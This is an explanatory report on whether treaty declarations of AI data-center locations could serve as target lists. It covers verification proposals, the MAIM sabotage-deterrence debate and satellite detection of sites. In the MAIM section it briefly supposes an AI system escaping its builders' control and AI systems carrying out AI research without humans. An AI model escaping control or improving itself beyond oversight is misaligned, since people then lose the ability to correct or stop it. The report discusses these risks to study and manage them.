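# Declared AI data-center locations as target lists, and their effect on stability

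## How a list of AI data centers could become a target list

A compute declaration is a state's formal statement, under an international agreement, of where its AI data centers are and what they hold. "Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, most of which comes from specialized chips. Nearly every detailed proposal for limiting advanced AI by treaty relies on such declarations, because inspectors can find and count chips. A large stock of chips fills a building that draws power and gives off heat, while an algorithm fits on a memory stick. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) favors compute as a basis for checking AI agreements because it is physical and measurable, and few companies have much of it.

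Inspectors checking a limit on AI training have to know where the chips are, and so does anyone who wants to destroy them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats this as one case of a tradeoff between transparency and security. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is keeping its word, but a rival may exploit whatever it reveals. Inspectors want to confirm that every declared chip is where the state says it is, but a military that relies on those chips will not want a rival to know all their locations. The UN board's scientists think the tradeoff is most severe where basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal other strategic secrets.

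As of December 2026, no international agreement on AI obliges governments to declare their data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight designs for such agreements and treats all eight as proposals. The subject is topical because of the 2026 calls to pace frontier AI. In one of these, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort.

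### Why the largest sites are few, fixed and visible

A frontier data center is a site large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. Analysts compare sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations per second. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 10 megawatts.

Training a model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers over and over. Thousands of chips share the work and must keep exchanging results, which is quick inside one building and slow between distant ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect large training runs to stay in a few large data centers as long as nobody restricts them. A state secretly breaking a ban would have reason to scatter the work over many smaller sites. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately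 pessimistic premise, that developers can train across several sites with almost no loss of efficiency. Google has already trained a Gemini model in more than one data center. Developers therefore concentrate training because it is cheaper and more convenient, and they could come to do so less.

Moving a frontier data center is close to building a new one. Clancy and Naugle (2026) point out in *AI Sovereignty* that the newest AI cabinets run so hot that they need liquid cooling, and that older data centers may lack both the cooling and the power supply. Trucks could move the chips but not the cooling plant or the grid connection, so an address on a list stays accurate for years.

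Cooling equipment also makes large sites easier to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, which would need cooling towers or large chillers that few buildings of that size have. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the rooftop equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, everything fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. They conclude that outsiders can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents but are much less likely to find smaller ones. This threshold rests on a single open-source analysis, and they do not rule out that a determined state could hide a site ten times larger.

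### What the proposals would have states declare

Seven of the eight designs in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a registry of chip locations. The most explicit text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty is intended to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It is offered as an illustration for real negotiators to improve on.

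Under the draft, any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that the state has declared to a new International Superintelligence Agency. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would give the agency a register of the chips in these clusters, listing their locations, types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The sites would have to be physically accessible to inspectors, for instance within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights, and the agency could require a state to move its chips into fewer sites.

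The threshold of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is far below the size of a frontier data center. The drafters say in their commentary at If Anyone Builds It that they based it partly on training time. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which the draft would require a training run to be reported, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the level at which it would ban one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a very similar scheme. Both would let large data centers stay where they are, in private hands, under monitoring.

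Other designs require less. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose covering only clusters with the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, and they suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical. They distinguish declarations of ownership, which list a company's clusters, from declarations of use, which cover the models, data and code that run on them. Both would be confidential. They regard ownership as less sensitive because a competitor would benefit immediately from stealing a model but not from learning an address. Scher and Thiergart describe a version that states could start without new technology, in which governments report their data centers and chip counts to a registry and inspectors visit to check that a random sample of the chips is there.

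The length of the list depends on the threshold for declaring a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers of all kinds worldwide above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Only a small share of these hold AI chips, but the figures show how quickly the list could grow as the threshold falls. A high threshold gives a short list of sites that a capable rival has mostly found already. Lowering it adds many sites that the rival would struggle to find. The effect on security depends on the added targeting information, which is what a possible attacker learns from the declaration beyond what it already knows or could easily find out.

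The draft treaty's list is partly intended to be usable for attack. One article would allow states to respond to a dangerous AI project with cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military action to destroy them, as a last resort, and would commit the other parties not to treat a measured action of this kind as a provocation. According to the commentary, centralizing chips also makes them easier to destroy if a state persists in violating the treaty. Baker and colleagues, whose proposal is much milder, also mention that the known locations of clusters could inform enforcement. A government that signs a treaty like the draft has to consider that its partners may one day use its declaration to find and attack its data centers, and that the treaty may permit this.

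### Who would read it

A treaty partner is the most capable reader of the list. A great power can check on other states with its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. The draft treaty extends the term to cover cyber and signals intelligence, and would forbid states to interfere with one another's sensors or to hide from them. Its drafters think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centers are. If so, a treaty partner would learn little from the list about the biggest sites, but it could learn a good deal about the small ones and about which of several similar buildings holds the newest chips.

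Some other states would be parties to the agreement whose weak intelligence services would gain a lot from a shared register. Others would be outsiders who could see the list only through a leak or a friendly government. Their conflict with the host country might have nothing to do with AI. Iran, for example, struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 during a wider war. Proposals that send declarations to an agency bound to secrecy would reduce this exposure but not end it, because the list could still leak through the agency's staff, computers or member governments.

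Saboteurs and terrorists have no seat on any council, so they would gain from a declaration only if somebody published or stole it, and the press has already reported on many of the largest sites. Because they have no satellites, a precise list might add more to their knowledge than to a great power's. It might still matter less, since they are the least able to act on it. The harm from a leak to them would depend mainly on how well the owner guards the site.

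### The worry, link by link

Strategists distinguish preemptive attacks, which a state makes because the other side seems about to strike, from preventive attacks, which are meant to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. An attack on a training site would usually be preventive, because the attacker fears what the owner will be able to do once the model exists. The treaty refers to "pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but most of these would be preventive by the usual definition. A list of sites would matter less to a state planning a preventive attack, which may have months to find them itself, than to a state that expects missiles within the hour and can use only the locations it has on file.

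Counterforce means aiming at an enemy's weapons, especially its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. It depends on knowing the targets' exact locations. Threats against cities never required this knowledge because cities are on every map.

Clancy and Naugle's paper is mainly a diagram of causes and effects, without numbers, in which two rival nations each try to build up their own AI capacity and wear down the other's. An adversary could attack chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled workers, among other things. In their discussion, they argue that data centers become strategic targets as AI becomes an instrument of national power. They recall that Cold War planners kept target lists of airfields, nuclear silos and the facilities that served them, and they expect similar attention to the data centers that train and serve military AI. Besides bombing, they expect cyberattacks,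 tampering with supplies and campaigns to stir up local opposition to new sites.

This is a judgment about where competition is heading, and the model does not test it. But Cold War planners compiled their target lists from their own intelligence, without waiting for declarations, and a state that regards data centers as targets will presumably do the same. Clancy and Naugle give good reason to think that rivals will keep target lists of data centers, but this does not settle whether a treaty would improve those lists or make states more willing to act on them.

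The worry about declarations needs four things to be true together:

1. The declaration adds information that the reader did not have and could not cheaply get.
2. That information makes an attack more effective.
3. The attack would achieve something, such as a long delay to the rival's AI program.
4. The declaration leaves the motive to attack as strong as before, or strengthens it.

If any link in this chain fails, the list does little harm as a target list, though it may still give away other secrets. According to Harack and colleagues, the first link fails when a rival's intelligence services already know everything a declaration would reveal, because declaring it then involves no tradeoff. A rival could plausibly know the location of a very large site, but is much less likely to have a serial-number inventory of its contents.

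More information does not always help an attacker. A building that covers several city blocks is not hard to hit once an attacker has found it, so a more exact position may not help. A description of how the chips are connected could be more useful, particularly for planning a cyber operation. A treaty that gathers scattered chips into a few sites also makes each site a more valuable target, even if the register never leaks.

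An attack's effect depends on how much of an AI program relies on the sites the attacker can reach. If developers can split training across many places, or have already copied the finished model elsewhere, destroying one site would cost them money and delay the program but not end it.

The motive is the least settled of the four, because a declaration can strengthen or weaken it. Harack and colleagues warn that one state's pursuit of greater power can tempt others into preventive war. They quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a nation close to an overwhelming surprise weapon might do well to renounce it, if it could find a way, so that a frightened enemy would not strike first. Declarations and inspections offer a way, since they let a state show that it is not doing what its rival fears. But they could also show the rival that it has fallen further behind than it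 thought. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance, the threat to data centers is supposed to stay credible.

Baker and colleagues address the target-list objection in a footnote and consider it manageable. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, as they later did in detail under the START treaties, and that a state could protect its data centers through deterrence and shielding. The precedent shows that rivals have accepted this kind of risk, but it is weaker evidence that the risk is small for AI, because many of the weapons on those lists could survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. A data center cannot retaliate, so deterring an attack on one depends on the state's other forces and on the attacker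 believing that the state would use them in response.

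## Deterrence by sabotage and what it asks of data centers

The best-known case for leaving data centers open to attack comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. The paper is about what governments would do if they saw a rival about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their answer is MAIM, whose name echoes the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

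### Why a rival would attack

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that other governments would have reason to fear a state that alone had superintelligence, because it could quickly invent weapons that nobody else had, perhaps including some able to disarm a nuclear power. They compare its position with that of the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A later defense, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), emphasizes speed more than any particular weapon, since the leading state would keep producing breakthroughs faster than anyone could answer them. That state could promise to use its power peacefully, but Hendrycks and Khoja say such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia.

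Other countries would also fear a project that went wrong, because a system that escaped its builders' control could endanger everyone, including the builders' allies. A rival government therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it expects success or disaster.

The danger is urgent because of the prospect of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. Hendrycks and Khoja note that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give a rival time to notice and act.

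Rivals also have the means to sabotage a frontier AI project. Frontier training depends on enormous buildings that give off too much heat to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A government racing to build superintelligence must therefore expect a rival to sabotage the project before it finishes. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that this is already the default, without any treaty, and that the result may be a stalemate in which no government tries. It rejects a moratorium as unstable because either side could break it, and it advises the United States against a national crash program like the Manhattan Project because rivals would easily find its data centers.

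### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage of an AI project, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centers to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A government would normally start low. Each step would show the other side how seriously it took the matter and leave time to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage of a training run for the start of a war. They think strikes on data centers would probably be unnecessary.

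Under MAD, the near certainty of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking first. Under MAIM, a rival instead acts first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that the threat works even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage, because a government that expects its project to fail has little reason to begin. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. The top steps of MAIM's escalation ladder are deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the failure of the project itself.

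### Vulnerability on purpose

Denial works only while the data centers stay vulnerable, so the paper proposes that governments keep them that way. Its model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation. States would similarly agree not to fortify their largest data centers. Burying one would be slow and expensive anyway, but the paper warns that even a rumor of fortification could convince a rival that a dash had begun. It also proposes putting large sites far from cities, as Cold War planners did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

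Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections because many large data centers run ordinary services such as chatbots, and a frightened government that could not tell which one held the dangerous project might attack them all. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another's unarmed aircraft observe their territory, as a precedent for openness that calms suspicion. AI systems might do some of the inspecting by examining the code at a site and reporting only whether it complies, so that the owner's secrets stay inside. Owners would still protect their models from terrorists and disloyal staff, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider security good enough to keep out a superpower much less important.

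MAIM does not strictly require states to disclose the locations of their data centers, since its authors expect rivals to find the big sites anyway. One defender of MAIM came closer to proposing a declaration in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, one of the main critiques. The commenter suggested that states that valued mutual vulnerability might agree to concentrate their compute and to be open about how much they have, where it is and what it is doing.

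A rival can use declared amounts of compute and addresses to work out which sites it could hit, but it needs to know how the sites are used to decide which ones it can leave alone. A compute declaration that stopped at addresses might therefore lengthen the list of sites that a worried government keeps on file. The MAIM argument needs that list to be narrower, which depends on believable information about what each site does. This information is much harder to supply because the same chips can serve customers one month and train a model the next, so an inspection in March does not establish how a building is used in June.

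The draft treaty to ban superintelligence also relies on vulnerability, since it would gather chips in declared facilities partly to make them easier to destroy. It does not require remote sites, because its drafters think a data center could probably be shut down after a violation without much harm to its surroundings, and they note that modern data centers are often near cities already. The first reason is convincing for a power cut but less so for a missile. The second is practical, because a remote-siting rule would mean rebuilding many existing data centers.

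Remote siting would save lives in an attack, but that would also make an attack easier to justify, so governments may not want to do it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that while some Cold War practice followed the advice to build remotely, other states and groups have instead hidden their projects, fortified them or placed them among civilians.

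### Doubts about the threat itself

Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. Declaring data-center locations deserves a similar defense, because some of the strongest objections to MAIM would apply even if no state did so.

One of these concerns red lines, the thresholds that would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but progress toward superintelligence is gradual, and a government can advance in steps too small to justify a war. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy call this the salami-slicing problem. David Abecassis develops the point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hendrycks's red line is fully automated AI research, and Abecassis thinks no one could set it any later. A system that writes software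 for ordinary customers is already close to one that can improve AI, so an outsider would get little warning. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they often make a model more capable after its main training has ended. A foreign government would have to judge the same things from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence works without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Courts likewise enforce laws that ask only for "reasonable" conduct. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if talks failed to clarify a line, the first small acts of sabotage would. The cyber example is weaker than they suggest. Everybody would notice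 if a national power grid went down, but outsiders might not know for weeks whether a company had begun a recursion.

Abecassis would move the red line back to something outsiders can see, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. The draft treaty does this with its low limit on undeclared clusters. Declarations would then help define the red line, because a large cluster missing from the list would itself be a violation. Abecassis acknowledges that moving the line back would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

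Retaliation is a harder problem for MAIM, and no list of sites would solve it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data center would be more serious. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and the United States could encourage that choice by threatening massive retaliation in advance. Mowshowitz suspects that missile attacks on many data centers would lead to full-scale war. He also notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

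Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are holding MAIM to the standards of MAD, which needs reliable retaliation, while MAIM does not. That is true of the attacker's threat of sabotage, but the objection is about the victim's threat to retaliate. A government that fears a nuclear reply to its sabotage may not attempt it, and its rival then has less reason to hold back. The escalation ladder is a better answer, because its lower rungs are things governments already do to one another.

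Three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, doubted that even a believable threat of sabotage would deter. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a state that halts its program under threat loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a government might race regardless. They say that sabotage and the threat of it would still slow such a government by making it spend on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The RAND researchers also called the threat unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words describe the pursuit of total dominance and that sabotage is self-defense.

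Delaney (2025) estimates probabilities for the dispute in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, with the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker. He puts the chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence at about 70%. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack hard enough to delay the American program by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three is roughly 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, and multiplying them treats the steps as largely independent, although Delaney says that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the Americans to escalate. Most of his doubt concerns what the two governments would believe and risk. Little of it concerns finding the data centers, since he describes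 today's compute as very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage.

### Doubts about what rivals can see

Other objections do depend on what a declaration contains. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are unreliable measures of progress, because new algorithms, model designs and better ways of learning from data may matter as much. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers, and even a complete and accurate list of China's data centers would not have warned them.

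A list could also cause a false alarm. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead and begin sabotage, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud service. A register like the draft treaty's would record the chips but not their purpose, so officials would also need a declared purpose and some way to check it.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government would have to threaten an attack over a red line that it could not monitor until the threat had won it inspections. To avoid this, it would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI services or targets outside AI, and he doubts that anybody has tried this before. Hendrycks and Khoja do not address the circularity directly, but they expect rivals to begin with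 espionage and accept verification later, because mutual visibility is safer than an all-out race. Declarations under a treaty would avoid the problem, since the states would exchange the information. But they would first have to be willing to negotiate, which the threat was supposed to bring about.

Poor information also creates pressure to strike early. In Arnold's version, each government reasons that the other will attack once it suspects a breakthrough, and that it had better attack first. Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other so anxiously that it misread what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility would drive states toward early or mistaken attacks. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their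 models. Unlike Arnold and Rehman's group, they think the remedy is transparency backed by threats. Addresses alone would do little to help a government judge how far its rival had got, though they would let it act on its fear sooner.

The objection about secrecy bears most directly on declared locations. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should not want AI companies to reach security level 5, the top of a common scale, meaning protection against the most capable state attackers. Weaker security lets foreign spies see what a project is doing and cyberattacks succeed, so a rival has less need of missiles. It also lets the rival steal the finished model. The commenter who defended MAIM regards theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states.

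Mowshowitz expects human sabotage and cyberattacks to become harder over time, as AI systems take over more of the work and error checking and companies begin to defend themselves seriously. He also thinks the rewards for secrecy are immense. If a rival's spies lost their access, it would still know where the buildings were, but it could no longer see what happened inside or interfere quietly, so force would be its main remaining option. A state that declared its addresses and then sealed its sites would put a rival in this position. Inspections could let the rival see inside again, but they would not restore its ability to interfere quietly.

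Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, would instead make attacks futile. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* he argues that advanced AI will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify an attack. He also doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He wants the two governments to formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each could then protect itself by hiding, dispersing and fortifying its sites and building spare capacity. He argues that the Cold War did not become a direct war because both sides' forces could survive a first strike, and that MAIM does the opposite by institutionalizing the first strike. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise recommend a more resilient AI industry in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic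 Risk and Promoting Stability*.

A state can declare its compute and still fortify its sites or build spare capacity, but it can't hide the sites. Mazarr also wants the fullest possible knowledge of China's AI programs, and a government that hid its own sites while seeking full knowledge of its rival's could hardly sign a treaty requiring both to list them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an opaque, heavily fortified race to end in panic. A treaty could instead let states fortify sites that they had declared and opened to inspectors. Supporters of MAIM would then lose their assurance that a rival could always wreck a dangerous project, and would have to rely on inspectors to notice one in time.

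## What rivals can already see without a declaration

Many facts about the largest AI data centers are already public. Iran could feature the Stargate data center in the United Arab Emirates in a video without any government having declared it. Researchers and companies find such sites, estimate their computing power and track their construction monthly. Intelligence agencies can presumably learn more, since they also have spies, hackers and better satellites.

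### What gives a large site away

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment on the roof or the ground outside, rows of backup generators (usually diesel), and a nearby substation. There is almost always a substation because even sites that generate their own electricity tend to connect to the grid eventually. Satellite images can also show the power lines, and according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it seems unlikely that any large data center currently gets its electricity through buried ones.

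Public documents give details about data centers that satellite images cannot. In the United States, developers need air quality permits for the generators, and the applications often give the address, the owner, the number of generators and the number of buildings planned. Local governments typically post these documents online. Companies also announce their sites, sometimes with the number of chips. Epoch AI often learns of a site from such sources and then checks satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in one Mississippi county, Epoch's analysts searched images of the county, found a large area of cleared land with likely data-center buildings on it, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

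### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two large sites with what companies and officials had said about them. The trained image analyst who made the comparison had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two efforts are not independent.

Khazna, a Gulf data-center builder, announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, in October 2024. A picture taken five months earlier shows two fenced construction yards there, though nobody had yet confirmed that the land was for a data center. The company's statement that work had begun fits the images. In its next update, on April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The analyst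 acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had first promised to open the site in the third quarter of 2025. By April it expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026, which the analyst considers much more realistic.

In Memphis, the analyst studied xAI's Colossus data center, which was already running. The local utility had published a satellite picture marking two substations and their capacities. The analyst found a third, about as large as the bigger of the two, and inferred that it could supply about 150 megawatts. The utility said that xAI had requested another 150 megawatts and that a substation was being built to supply it. Counting the cooling units gave a much rougher estimate for the whole site, between 200 and 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. Photographs from a commissioned flight also showed 35 temporary gas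 turbines, in breach of xAI's permit for 15. After public complaints xAI removed some of them, and a satellite picture from October 2025 shows 12.

Satellite pictures of this kind show only the outside of a building, not the chips or racks, although pictures taken before the roof goes on may show where the racks will stand. A substation beside a data center may serve other customers, and smaller data centers can occupy ordinary buildings. The federation doubts that analysts could find even the largest sites from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Satellite images are best for monitoring a site that somebody has already located.

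### What Epoch AI can measure, and how well

Public information about AI data centers has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database of 13 American sites in November 2025. A year later the database covered 96 sites around the world, totaling 15.1 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of what it misses is probably in places Epoch AI has not yet researched or in sites below 100 megawatts, which get less news coverage.

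Epoch AI's analysts count a site's cooling units and fans and estimate how much heat they can remove. They use that to estimate the power the chips could draw, and from the power, the number of chips. Where they had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

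Epoch AI's best-documented Chinese case is Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) distinguishes the AI buildings from the others by their cooling. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but one zone has far fewer cooling towers, so it is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Elsewhere on the campus, Cottier and Bye found four finished buildings with dense cooling and estimated that these could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the four seemed to be running, based on water vapor above a cooling tower and the colored ghosts that appear around fans when their blades are moving.

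The number of chips was harder to estimate. Cottier and Bye took Huawei's estimated chip sales, assumed that chips go into service four months after sale, and inferred which chip models were installed. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the computing power of the largest American site. Outsiders therefore have only a very rough estimate of what is in the buildings, even though they know exactly where the buildings are.

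Rivals can also date the construction. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page gives a timeline from the first land clearing in October 2023 to the completion filing for the fourth building, which a local government announced in September 2026. A rival following the same sources would know about a new building long before a treaty required anyone to register its chips.

### How small a site can be and still be found

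The drafters' commentary on the treaty to ban superintelligence assesses each size of site, and Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison covers a similar range of sizes.

| Size in H100-equivalents | If Anyone Builds It | Koopmanschap and Barten, if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | Detectable |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite |
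| 1,000 | Unclear | Much harder |
| 100 or fewer | Possibly quite difficult | Infeasible from outward appearance |

The two agree that detection becomes unreliable somewhere below 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten base their threshold on a single analysis, Joshua Clymer's test of a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Recognizing a data center in an image is easier than searching a whole country for one, which the Federation of American Scientists doubts satellites can do alone. The drafters have in mind intelligence services, which can combine satellites with other sources. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists whistleblowers, energy use, customs records and financial transactions among the sources a government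 could use without the other state's permission.

Sales records are much better for identifying who owns AI chips than for locating them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. The largest possible hidden cluster would therefore contain roughly a million chips, which is still very large.

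Wasil and colleagues mention that a state could make a site harder to find by putting it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant, where heavy equipment attracts no notice. Scher and Thiergart add that reactors like those on aircraft carriers, which can supply up to a few hundred megawatts, might power a secret site without a grid connection. They also estimate that chips become about 1.6 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building would hold about four times as much computing power after three years, so sites of a given computing power will become easier to hide. For now, a Chinese site is easier to notice than an American one with the same computing power, because China's chips are less efficient. By Epoch AI's figures, Horinger uses about two kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice Koopmanschap and Barten's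 rule of thumb.

### The United States and China

Outsiders can follow American sites through permits, utility statements, company accounts and local newspapers, but they have less information about Chinese sites. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch AI's data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 then in the database, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) point out in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that ByteDance, the largest tenant of Chinese data centers, files no public accounts, that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and that most of the sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of China's data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

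These difficulties slow outsiders down more than they stop them. SemiAnalysis, where Everlyn and colleagues work, sells a database of more than 1,000 Chinese data centers to anyone willing to pay. It identifies tenants building by building and gives construction schedules to 2032. The press sometimes learns of a Chinese site before it is built. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report of a site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab that might partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the report.

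Chinese officials and state media disclose more about regions than about individual sites. Trivium China (2026), citing official media, puts Inner Mongolia's AI computing power at 277 exaflops, about 17% of the national figure. Outsiders remain unsure of the national total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including computing power rented abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, 37 times the estimate for Horinger.

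If the United States and China declared their AI data-center locations on the same terms, a reader without secret intelligence would learn much more from the Chinese list than from the American one. How much this difference matters between the two governments depends on what American agencies already know about Chinese sites, which is secret. China could reasonably regard its declaration as the larger concession and ask for something in return.

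### A declaration, field by field

Addresses add information mainly about the smaller sites, but a register is also valuable because it is complete. Public directories of data centers vary in completeness and accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A verified register updated every 90 days would save a poorly informed government years of work.

Declaring chip counts would reveal more. Outsiders usually infer the type of chip from what the owner has been buying, so an inspected declaration would replace a range like Horinger's with a number. It would also record upgrades, which may barely change the outside of a building. An exact count would help a rival judge how far ahead the other side is and which site would be the greatest loss, but it would not affect whether an attack on a building succeeds.

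Outsiders know who owns most American sites, but often not who rents the chips, because AI developers make private deals with cloud companies. In China, ownership can be uncertain too. ByteDance rents nearly all of its data-center space, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* page, about a large campus run by the landlord VNET, describes the chips there only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance".

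The power supply of a large American site is often public in some detail, as the Memphis case shows. Outsiders know less when the cables run underground or the power plant is off-site. The register in the draft treaty covers chips and would not require information about power supply, and a government worried about targeting has no reason to volunteer it.

Satellites are of little help in telling whether a site trains new models or serves customers. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says in a report by DataCentreNews UK that they can show whether all or only some sections of a facility are operating, but heat looks the same whatever the chips are computing. For a Google site in Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page gives a definite owner but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Epoch AI's definition of an AI data center groups together sites that experiment with,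 train or deploy models.

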